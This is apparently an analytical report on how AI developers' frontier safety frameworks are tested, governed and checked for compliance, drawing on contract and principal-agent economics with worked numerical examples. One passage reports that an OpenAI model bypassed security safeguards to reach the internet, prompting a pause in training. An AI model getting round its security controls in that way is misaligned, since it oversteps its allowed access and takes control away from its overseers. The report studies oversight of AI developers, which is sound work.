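# Evaluator discretion in pre-deployment AI safety assessments: what developers say they will test and what they do

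## What developers promise to test, and who does the testing

A frontier safety framework sets out how an AI developer will test its most capable models for severe risks and respond to the results. These risks usually include help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In most frameworks, the developer promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, it will protect the model more strongly or stop.

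METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. METR found that all twelve include some provision for accountability and later updates, but that only nine define levels of dangerous ability, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven state an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. The frameworks began as voluntary, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

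### From training to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the whole path of a model in some detail, so it is a good example. The case of a newly trained model and one danger, biological weapons, illustrates how it works.

OpenAI must first decide whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release externally, as well as updates and internal systems that could plausibly reach a new level of danger. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, decides doubtful cases.

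Staff then run the tests, starting with automated ones. For biology, these include questions by domain experts on five stages of creating a biological threat, including troubleshooting laboratory processes. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest danger. A low score is weak evidence of safety unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. This effort, called elicitation, involves giving the model tools, repeated attempts or further training to draw out all it can do. OpenAI promises to use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It still treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better techniques. A test can also become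 saturated, which means that models score so high that it no longer distinguishes safe from dangerous ability.

The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is the ability to give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Automated test scores are only proxies for this ability. Staff compile the scores in a report, and the advisory group either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or calls for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or probing by human experts. OpenAI describes the outcome as a holistic judgment on all the evidence.

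Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "alert thresholds", which should be triggered before a model reaches a critical level. When one is triggered, Google assesses how close the model is to that level. If the model is still distant from it and the risk is acceptable, Google's response may include moving the alert threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

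If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI has to choose safeguards to reduce the risk, such as misuse filters, monitoring of users, and protection against theft of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each with a safeguard, and report how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose others. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, that it announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the competitor.

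Developers release a model with a system card, also called a model card or model report, which describes their safety tests and the results. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing, the evaluations in each risk area and the reasoning behind the decision to release, though it reserves the right to redact or summarise. Since 2026, Anthropic has also produced risk reports, which assess the risk from all its models. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one every three to six months, whether or not a new model has come out.

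### Who decides, and who can overrule

An assessor is anyone who carries out or judges a safety assessment, whether the developer's own staff, a contracted organisation or a government institute. Kumari reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

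OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can act without the group's participation. The board of directors may reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments that the board's Safety and Security Committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

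At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve it together. These two make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on the development and release plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to a risk that other developers already impose. The officer both implements the Responsible Scaling Policy and makes the judgment calls on how to interpret it. The policy lets employees report suspected breaches to the officer or to other recipients, including a board member if the complaint concerns the officer.

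According to Google (2026), a forum called Launch Review approves model releases at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and a council of senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, complements it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, calls the framework's new governance section thin and criticises the framework as a whole for still depending on internal judgment.

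Outside assessors, which include evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, have a smaller part. OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate a model if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers write public comments. Neither company's framework gives an outside assessor the power to stop a release, so outsiders can influence the decision mainly through argument and publicity.

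Formal authority is also of little use to people who cannot see what happened. Homewood, Williams and colleagues make this point in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), noting that the people who implement a framework know far more about it than senior management, the board, governments or the public. Economists call this a principal-agent relationship, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent that has its own interests and better information. The board is the principal of its test teams and, more loosely, the public is the principal of the developer. Economists also call a fact verifiable if it can be proved to an outside judge. The whole test team may know that elicitation was hasty, yet nobody may be able to prove it from the system card.

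### Four kinds of gap

No framework specifies what must happen in every circumstance, so someone has to decide some cases later. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. A framework is a one-sided promise rather than a contract, but its gaps also give assessors discretion, meaning room to choose among tests, methods, readings of a clause or conclusions that the text does not rule out. A deviation, by contrast, is a difference between what the framework in force required and what the developer did, whether or not the developer disclosed or justified it.

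A developer's practice can differ from its promises in four ways: it can skip or weaken a promised test, judge a result leniently, read a clause narrowly, or rewrite the framework.

If the text clearly requires a test, skipping it is a plain deviation, but weakening it is harder to spot. For example, a team could run all the promised biology questions on the version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. The model would score lower than under the elicitation OpenAI describes, and the system card could still truthfully list the test.

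Lenient judgment begins after the tests, when a model exceeds the preset score but the assessors conclude on further study that it still falls short of the threshold. They may decide that the questions had leaked into its training data, or that the skills in question do not add up to a usable weapon. These can be good reasons, but it matters whether the assessors would have examined a reassuring score as closely as they examined the alarming one.

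Developers can read their testing commitments narrowly when the key terms are vague. Google, for instance, repeats its full assessment for an updated model only if the model has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that the change could materially undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. An assessor who sets a high bar for "meaningful" will seldom have to repeat the full assessment, and it would be difficult to show that they broke a rule.

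The best-known case of a developer rewriting its safety commitments is Anthropic's. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that the company removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

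Whether rewriting a framework breaks a promise depends on how the promise was understood. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) described such commitments as early drafts that companies should try out, find wanting and revise. On that view, rewrites are part of the plan, and frequent revision is even a good sign. This report measures deviations against the framework in force at the time, so a rewrite is not itself a deviation. But conduct that would have been a deviation in January may be compliant in March, so the date of a decision matters as much as its content. Anthropic put five successive versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

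Developers can also depart from their frameworks by being stricter. Google states that other considerations may lead it to apply tougher measures than its framework specifies. In 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. None of them first had to show that a model had crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties, now lists this kind of precaution as an example of its safety margins. Such precaution is an exercise of discretion if the framework provides for it and a deviation, though hardly an objectionable one, if the framework requires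 proof first. It also lets the developer leave open the question of what the model can do.

Two later cases are less clear. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, a decision its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called proactive. It also reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September, after one of them bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet. Anthropic's delay seems to go beyond what its framework requires, since the framework contains no general duty to pause. OpenAI's pause may or may not have gone beyond its own framework, which required a halt if the model had reached the Critical threshold and adequate safeguards were not yet specified.

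### Following the framework, and having a good one

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether a developer followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk. A developer may run every test it promised and still miss the main danger because no test covers it. Its model would then be more dangerous than one too weak to hurt anyone, even if the weaker model's developer skipped a required test.

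Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers the policy's main procedural commitments and, in the company's words, "not substantive outcomes". A favourable result would show that the reports came out on time and went to the right people, but not that the safeguards work. OpenAI has committed to carrying out its own assessment of the adequacy of its Frontier Governance Framework at least every twelve months, and to drawing up a remediation plan if it finds that it has not adhered to the EU's code of practice.

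No one knows how often developers keep to their frameworks. In the broadest survey of the evidence, the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that external assessments of compliance "remain limited", in part because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there is no standardised external audit. They also cite a study of AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies fulfilled some measures more than others, and they infer that adherence to such commitments probably varies between companies and areas of risk. This evidence is indirect because those commitments were not the frameworks themselves. For most individual releases, an outsider judging compliance has to start from the developer's own account.

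## Why a framework leaves assessors discretion

Frameworks leave gaps, and the people who apply them know more than the people who rely on them. Economists have studied both problems since the 1970s, mostly in firms and supply contracts. Their models fit AI developers in some respects but not in others.

### Where the text runs out

Suppose a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book, and the contract with the printer does not mention a second print run. If a second run later looks profitable, the owner of the printing press has the right to decide whether to print it. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, use this example to distinguish specific rights, which a contract spells out, from residual rights, which cover everything else. They define ownership as holding the residual rights. Specifying every decision in advance is too expensive because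 the best decision depends on too many possible circumstances. Once the circumstances are clear, only a few choices matter and the parties can easily describe them.

A framework can be seen as a short list of specific rights that a developer has given up. OpenAI, for example, has given up the right to test only the version of a model that refuses dangerous requests. As the model's owner, the developer keeps the remaining rights and usually names someone to exercise them, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

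The holder of residual rights can use them to save money. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power station that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The station needs pure coal, but the parties cannot list every impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal costs less to mine but more to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. A test team is in a similar position to the mine if its framework promises a test without specifying how much effort to make, since using poor tools and making few attempts per question also save money.

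Hart's other main example, private prisons, is closer to AI safety because people outside the contract bear much of the harm. Governments write detailed contracts with prison companies on food, hygiene and health care, but the contracts leave the quality of the guards largely unspecified. A company can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards who cannot handle violence. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny concluded that the case for private provision is weak for maximum-security prisons and stronger for services whose customers can punish poor quality by going elsewhere. Customers who choose an AI model for its price and abilities probably put little pressure on its developer to test it well for biological weapons risks.

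Some gaps remain in a framework even when everyone foresees the issue, because a clause is useless if it depends on a fact that can't be verified. Grossman and Hart treat managers' investments as unverifiable, and the quality of elicitation probably is too. The drafter must then choose between a precise clause about something provable, such as the number of attempts per question, and a vague clause about what matters. The precise clause encourages teams to stop once they reach the number, while the vague one leaves them to judge their own effort.

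The theory fits less well on bargaining. In Grossman and Hart's basic model, two parties sign a contract, invest, and then renegotiate at no cost and with equal information, so the later decision is always efficient. The inefficiency is in the earlier investment, because each side invests too little or in the wrong things when it expects the other to have more bargaining power later. A framework is usually one-sided, so the public cannot bargain with the developer over a case the framework leaves open. The public cannot offer to pay for better elicitation the way the power station can offer to pay for cleaner coal. A gap in a framework can therefore lead directly to a bad safety decision, which does not happen in the basic model. The power station can also protect itself by buying the mine, which gives it the residual rights. The closest equivalent for the public is a law that lets a regulator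 decide some of the open cases.

### Whether better drafting would help

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that a lack of foresight need not do any harm. People who don't know which goods they will want in ten years may still be able to say how much they could gain or lose and how likely each outcome is. They can then write the contract in terms of gains and losses and fill in the physical details later. Each side must report those details truthfully, and economists have designed games for that purpose.

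Hart explains one such game with the coal mine. Suppose the mine's manager receives more if her costs are higher, and claims a cost of 10 when the true figure is 6. The power station knows the truth and can challenge her. She then pays a large fine to a third party and must say whether she would supply coal at 8. If she agrees, she reveals that she lied, and the station collects the fine. If she refuses, the challenge fails and the station pays a fine too. Because she foresees this, she tells the truth from the start. Maskin and Tirole show that a lack of foresight does no harm under fairly general conditions if the parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate. In the models economists usually study, the result holds even if they can renegotiate, as long as they dislike risk.

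Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, and Segal (1999) replied with models in which gaps do matter. In Segal's model, the parties cannot prevent renegotiation, and only one of many possible trades will turn out to be efficient. As the number of possible trades grows, the best contract loses its advantage over one that leaves the choice of trade open. Hart is uneasy about these replies because they also assume that the parties do not mind risk and cannot use third parties. He gives more weight to the fact that he knows of no real contract containing a game like the one above, and concludes that people are not fully rational. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, said he disputed only some of the theory's foundations, not its conceptual achievements.

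Maskin and Tirole's objection is partly right for frameworks. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology describes an outcome, meaningful help to a novice, which the company could write down without knowing which tests would exist two years later. Being unable to foresee the tests is therefore a weaker excuse for vagueness than it seems. Getting a truthful report on whether a model has reached the threshold is harder. Maskin and Tirole's solution needs a second party who knows whether the model has reached it and can challenge a false report. The public doesn't know this, but an outside assessor with full access to the model could play that part, as could an employee if the company allowed it.

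Vagueness also has a drawback, which Hart studied with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder in laboratory experiments. Students playing buyers could offer sellers either a fixed price or a range from which the buyer would later choose the price. Buyers earned more with the fixed price, although the range should have been more profitable because it allowed trade even when the seller's costs were high. Sellers who got a low price from within the range often felt cheated and delivered worse quality, even though this cost them money too. A developer that picks the most convenient reading of a vague clause may likewise lose the goodwill of staff who expected a stricter one. The comparison is loose, because the sellers had competed for their contracts beforehand, which seems to be why they accepted even a bad fixed price as fair.

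### Effort that outsiders cannot see

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed a principal who sees the result of an agent's work but not the effort behind it. In one example, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine will run before it breaks down. The owner can tie the repairman's pay to the running time, but the running time also depends on luck, and the repairman dislikes risk. The best contract therefore balances motivating him against limiting his risk. In Holmstrom's numerical version, the repairman puts in half the effort that the owner could demand if effort were visible.

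A capability test is similar, since the score depends on both the model and the testers' effort. But while a repairman's hard work brings the owner good news, testers who work hard at elicitation are more likely to bring their employer bad news (a higher score and perhaps a delayed release). Executives who reward testers for convenient results will therefore get less elicitation, even without asking for it.

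Holmstrom also proved that any additional information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. This is a good argument for publishing the number of attempts, the hours that experts spent and the tools they used, even though none of these figures proves that the testers tried hard. The argument is weaker here than for the repairman's employer, who can adjust the repairman's pay, because most readers of a system card can only adjust their opinion of the developer. They also have few results to learn from, since the disasters that frameworks address are rare, unlike machine breakdowns.

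Measuring some kinds of effort can reduce others. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests did not measure. Some teachers may also cheat, as one in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus when an agent's tasks compete for attention and the principal can measure only some of them.

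A company can easily measure how many of the promised tests its team ran and whether the report was on time, but not whether anyone looked for dangers that the tests did not cover. Anthropic's annual outside review mainly covers procedure, so if the company rewarded staff for a favourable review, they would probably produce good paperwork and search less. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and restricting competing activities where performance is hard to assess. A developer could follow this advice by giving the search for dangerous abilities to people on fixed salaries who have no responsibility for release dates. The theory assumes that people dislike effort and need a reason to make it, but many safety testers presumably care about the risks, which makes the problem less serious for them.

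### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on information. A chief executive with final say over a release has formal authority.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate both try to find out which of several projects is best. The superior picks her own favourite if she succeeds. Otherwise, she accepts whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because choosing blindly could be much worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the superior becomes informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 80% of the time. The superior then makes the real decision in 20% of cases and the subordinate in 64% (80% of the remaining 80%). In the other 16%, neither is informed and they do nothing.

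Subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded or the decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole mention that company directors, and outside members of a thesis jury, usually have to approve a document if they first get involved when it is finished. A board that first sees the test results in the week of a release would be in much the same position. But closer supervision gives subordinates less reason to find things out, and sometimes less reason to pass on what they know, because they expect to be overruled.

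Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that subordinates' private interests can lead them to recommend the wrong project. At an AI developer, the strongest interest in a quick release may instead be at the top. If testers are more cautious than executives, the public benefits when the testers have real authority. A well-informed chief executive may then do more harm than an ignorant one by overruling the testers or pressing them for a convenient answer. The default may also differ. In the economic model, no project goes ahead if nobody knows enough, whereas a developer with inconclusive tests may release its AI system anyway. It can also choose a safer default, as three developers did with their precautionary safeguards in 2025.

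### Worked example one: declaring a threshold crossed

A simple calculation shows how these incentives affect a developer's judgment. All the numbers are illustrative.

After testing a model, a developer believes with probability p that it has crossed a capability threshold. Declaring this costs the developer K, which includes delay, extra safeguards and lost sales. A correct denial costs nothing. Outsiders detect a false denial with probability d, and the developer then loses F through fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

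The expected loss from a denial is p × d × F. The developer declares a crossing only if this is at least K, so p must be at least K/(dF). With K = 10, F = 40 and d = 0.5, the cut-off is 10/20 = 0.5. If d falls to 0.2, the cut-off rises to 10/8 = 1.25. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the developer never declares a crossing, even when it is certain of one.

Suppose the public loses 200 from a wrong denial, whether or not anyone detects it. If the public also counts K as a real cost, it wants a declaration once p × 200 reaches 10, at p = 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.5, the developer denies a crossing that the public would want it to declare. It can do so without lying, by saying that a crossing is less likely than not. A framework that does not say how sure the assessors must be leaves this range to their discretion.

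The public can narrow the range by lowering K, raising d or raising F:

| Case | K | d | F | Developer declares from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.5 | 40 | p = 0.50 |
| Weaker detection | 10 | 0.2 | 40 | never |
| Declaring costs half as much | 5 | 0.5 | 40 | p = 0.25 |
| Certain detection | 10 | 1 | 40 | p = 0.25 |
| Penalty ten times higher | 10 | 0.5 | 400 | p = 0.05 |

Halving K has the same effect as doubling d or F. But d cannot exceed 1, so with a penalty of 40, better detection alone cannot bring the cut-off below 0.25. The developer's cut-off matches the public's when d × F equals the public's loss of 200, which requires a penalty of 400 if outsiders detect half of all wrong denials and 1,000 if they detect a fifth.

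Courts may not impose such penalties, and a developer may not be able to pay them. According to *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, a review, courts often lack the information to judge what the parties did, so people rely heavily on reputation and repeated dealings instead. For an AI developer, F may therefore consist largely of lost trust. Outside assessors can raise d, though how much may depend on who chooses and pays them, which economists have studied in field experiments on auditors. A developer can lower K by preparing safeguards before it needs them. If this also makes the safeguards cheaper for society, the public's cut-off falls too, from 0.05 to 0.025 when K is 5.

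So far p has been fixed, but the developer can influence it by deciding how hard to test. Suppose that p is 0.3 before a final round of testing, d is 0.2, and the other numbers are as at the start. If the developer skips the final tests and denies a crossing, its expected cost is 0.3 × 0.2 × 40 = 2.4. Suppose instead that it runs tests that establish whether the model has crossed the threshold and leave a record outsiders are sure to find. If the model has crossed, the developer declares it at a cost of 10, because denying it would cost 40. This happens 30% of the time, so the expected cost is 3. The developer is better off skipping the tests, even if they are free. The same is true whenever d × F is less than K, and under that condition the developer also never declares a crossing for an untested model. Weak enforcement therefore discourages developers from looking for evidence as well as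 from acting on it.

The example leaves out the developer's own concern about the harm. Executives who want to prevent a disaster for its own sake will behave as if F were higher and detection certain. The example also treats the developer as one person, although a tester and a chief executive may face very different values of K and F. A tester who would be blamed for a delay but never for a disaster could have a much higher cut-off than the company as a whole.

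### Worked example two: how much discretion to allow

If some discretion is unavoidable, a board or regulator still has to decide how much to allow. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999), citing Herbert Simon, defines authority as the right to pick a decision from an allowed set. Designing a framework partly means choosing that set. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies a principal who commits to such a set in advance and cannot use payments to influence a better-informed but biased agent. It finds that the best set is an interval, with no gaps, if the two sides have similar enough goals.

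The simplest version of the problem goes back to Holmstrom's work in 1977. The numbers here are again illustrative. The risk from a model can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The right level of safeguards equals the risk, and the loss from a wrong level is the square of the error. The assessor knows the risk exactly but prefers safeguards 0.2 below the right level. The board knows only how the risk is distributed.

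The board could fix one level of safeguards for all models. The best fixed level is 0.5, the average risk, and the expected loss is then the variance of the risk, 1/12 or about 0.083. If the board instead gives the assessor full discretion, safeguards are always 0.2 too low, and the loss is 0.2² = 0.040. Full discretion does better here than a fixed level, despite the assessor's bias, because safeguards then rise with the risk.

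The board can do better still by allowing discretion above a floor of 0.2. When the risk is above 0.4, which happens 60% of the time, the assessor chooses a level above the floor and sets safeguards 0.2 too low, as before. This contributes 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the expected loss. When the risk is below 0.4, which happens 40% of the time, the assessor would like to go below the floor but has to set 0.2. The error is then spread evenly from 0.2 too high to 0.2 too low, so its average square is 0.04/3, or about 0.013. This contributes about 0.005, bringing the total expected loss to about 0.029.

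No other floor does better. For a floor f and a bias b, the expected loss is (f³ + b³)/3 + b²(1 − f − b). Its derivative with respect to f is f² − b², which is zero when the floor equals the bias. Intuitively, the floor applies when the risk is between 0 and 0.4, and 0.2 is the average risk in that range. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) states the same rule in mirror image, as a cap on an agent who prefers decisions that are too high. Assessors with a stronger bias should therefore have less discretion. A floor of 0.5 would be too high, since the loss would be about 0.056, which is worse than with no floor.

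If the assessor only reported the risk and the board set the safeguards, the board would know that the assessor has a reason to understate the risk, so precise reports would not be credible. In this example, the most the assessor can credibly report is whether the risk is above or below 0.9, and the board responds with safeguards of 0.95 or 0.45. An assessor who sees a risk of exactly 0.9 wants 0.7, which is equally far from both, so has nothing to gain from misreporting. The expected loss is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/12, or about 0.061, which is higher than under full discretion. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal should delegate rather than ask for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is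 extreme. These findings are about decisions of degree, such as how strong the safeguards should be. Whether to declare a threshold crossed is a yes-or-no decision, and *Accept or Reject* describes a model of such decisions in which delegating and asking for advice lead to the same outcome.

All these figures depend on the assumptions. Squared losses penalize excessive safeguards as much as inadequate ones of the same size, but most people would consider a missed catastrophe much worse than unnecessary safeguards, which argues for a higher floor. The scale must also allow safeguards below 0, since an assessor with full discretion would choose a negative level when the risk is under 0.2. If 0 is the lowest possible level, it acts as a floor, and the loss under full discretion is about 0.035 instead of 0.040. The figures also assume that the bias is constant. Ball and Gao report that Nahum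 Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano relaxed this assumption in 1991 and found that an interval remains best unless the bias varies strongly with the risk. If it does, allowing only two decisions can be better.

For frameworks, the most doubtful assumption is that the principal can commit to the floor, because a developer that writes its own floor can also remove it. Repeated dealings may help somewhat. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a long-lived principal who faces a series of agents, and finds that a threshold rule is still best when the bias is small.

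The assessor in the example also knows the risk without investigating. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent has to make an effort to learn the facts. Discretion then has a further benefit, because people have more reason to investigate if they can act on what they find. In the worked example, an assessor who does not investigate would set safeguards at 0.3, with an expected loss of 0.083 by the assessor's own standards. Investigating removes all of this loss under full discretion but reduces it by only about 0.062 under the floor. The assessor therefore has about a quarter less reason to investigate under the floor, and none under a fixed rule.

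Ball and Gao show that when the bias is small, the best solution is to set a cap or floor and also forbid decisions close to the one an uninformed agent would choose. In this example, the board would rule out safeguards around 0.3. Assessors who had not done the work would have to choose a level that was clearly too strict or too lax by their own standards, so they would have more reason to investigate. A framework could have a similar effect by not accepting "inconclusive, with moderate safeguards" as a result.

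## Establishing what the framework required

An assessor deviates from a framework only if the version in force at the time ruled out what the assessor did. A reviewer therefore has to find that version and break it into clauses small enough to check one at a time. This takes care because developers often revise their frameworks and mix promises with hopes.

### Which version applied

A reviewer can mostly use dates to establish which version of Anthropic's policy applied to an assessment. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions and the day each took effect. On 10 February 2026, for example, the company explained on the same page why it thought Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Version 2.2 was in force that day, but version 3.0, which defines the threshold differently, replaced it two weeks later. A reviewer who downloaded the current policy would therefore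 check Opus 4.6 against rules that were not yet in force.

Summaries of changes are a poor substitute for the texts. On the same page, Anthropic describes version 2.1, of March 2025, as "minor updates" that added one threshold, split another and committed the company to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the changelog inside the policy, Anthropic also discloses that it had decided not to keep an earlier promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. The web page omits this decision. Anthropic offers marked-up comparisons for most of its small revisions, but the page lists none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0.

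The release date is usually the date that matters, but some clauses apply earlier. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before release at the High level, and safeguards during development as well at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that it had. OpenAI released the model two days later, with its *Safety overview* (2026). A reviewer therefore also needs to know which text applied in August and on what day the duty to have safeguards during development began.

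None of the three announcements gives the framework's version number, but a reviewer can compare the wording. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity had apparently not changed since the April 2025 version, which the September announcement matches almost word for word. In both, a model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

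The match is not evidence about the other clauses, one of which matters here. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it wrote that it would "evolve" the framework. The reviewer would have to find out whether an update took effect before Astra reached that level. Even if none did, "breach" would be too strong a word, because OpenAI had only said that it expected to make an update.

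### Turning the text into clauses

The main table in Anthropic's current policy lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could help create novel biological weapons, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security that would probably have to reach the fourth level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, so a reviewer who treated them as requirements could wrongly accuse the company of breaking its own policy.

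Anthropic's own plans also vary in strength. It promises that it "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections against misuse for simpler biological and chemical weapons, but it only "expects" to keep meeting the matching industry recommendation. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of what it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of these goals and replaced one with more detailed goals.

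Some duties depend on documents outside the framework. When a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes, usually in a later risk report. The reviewer therefore needs the latest risk report as well as the policy. Anthropic would still comply with this clause if it dropped a safeguard and reported the change.

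For each real promise, a reviewer should record six things: the trigger, the required act, who judges whether the trigger has occurred, the deadline, any exception, and the consequence of not complying. One of Anthropic's clauses on internal models shows why all six are useful. The trigger is internal use of a model whose risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of every model the company has publicly analysed. The required act is to publish an analysis of the risks. Anthropic judges whether the trigger has occurred, and the deadline is 30 days after it decides that it has. The clause contains no exception, although Anthropic may redact parts of the analysis. It also has no penalty of its own, so a failure would go through the company's general procedure for noncompliance.

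Outsiders can see when Anthropic published an analysis but not when it made the determination that started the 30-day deadline, so they cannot tell whether it met the deadline. The following table compares this clause with three others.

| Clause | Trigger | Required act and deadline | Who judges | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical threshold | A model reaches Critical capability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and OpenAI's leaders decide | Whether OpenAI announced the level and described its safeguards, but not whether all development stopped |
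| Google: repeat assessment | An updated model is meaningfully more capable, and Google believes this could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk | Repeat the full assessment | Google | Whether the update scores higher on public tests, but not what Google believed about the risk |
| Anthropic: internal models | Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analysed | Publish an analysis within 30 days | Anthropic | The date of publication, but not the date of the determination |
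| Anthropic: regular reports | Time since the last risk report | Publish a new report every three to six months | No judgment needed | Whether the report came out on time, but not whether it is complete |

The triggers in the first three clauses are hard to verify because they depend on what the developer believes or knows. In OpenAI's clause, the required act is hard to verify too. The last clause avoids this problem by using the calendar as its trigger, but its duty is then unrelated to how dangerous a model is. A drafter could combine the two approaches by counting time from an event that leaves a record, such as the first day more than a certain number of employees can use a model.

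OpenAI's clause also depends heavily on the word "specified". A developer can specify a safeguard long before it works, so the halt could end early. Another clause then requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, and the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do. A reviewer who recorded only one of these clauses would misjudge how strict the framework is.

The consequences of a breach are mostly internal. Both companies promise to investigate reported breaches and take proportionate corrective action. Anthropic also gives its board quarterly updates on these reports and must promptly notify the board of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. In that case, Anthropic "may" also inform the public.

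### How much the frameworks promise

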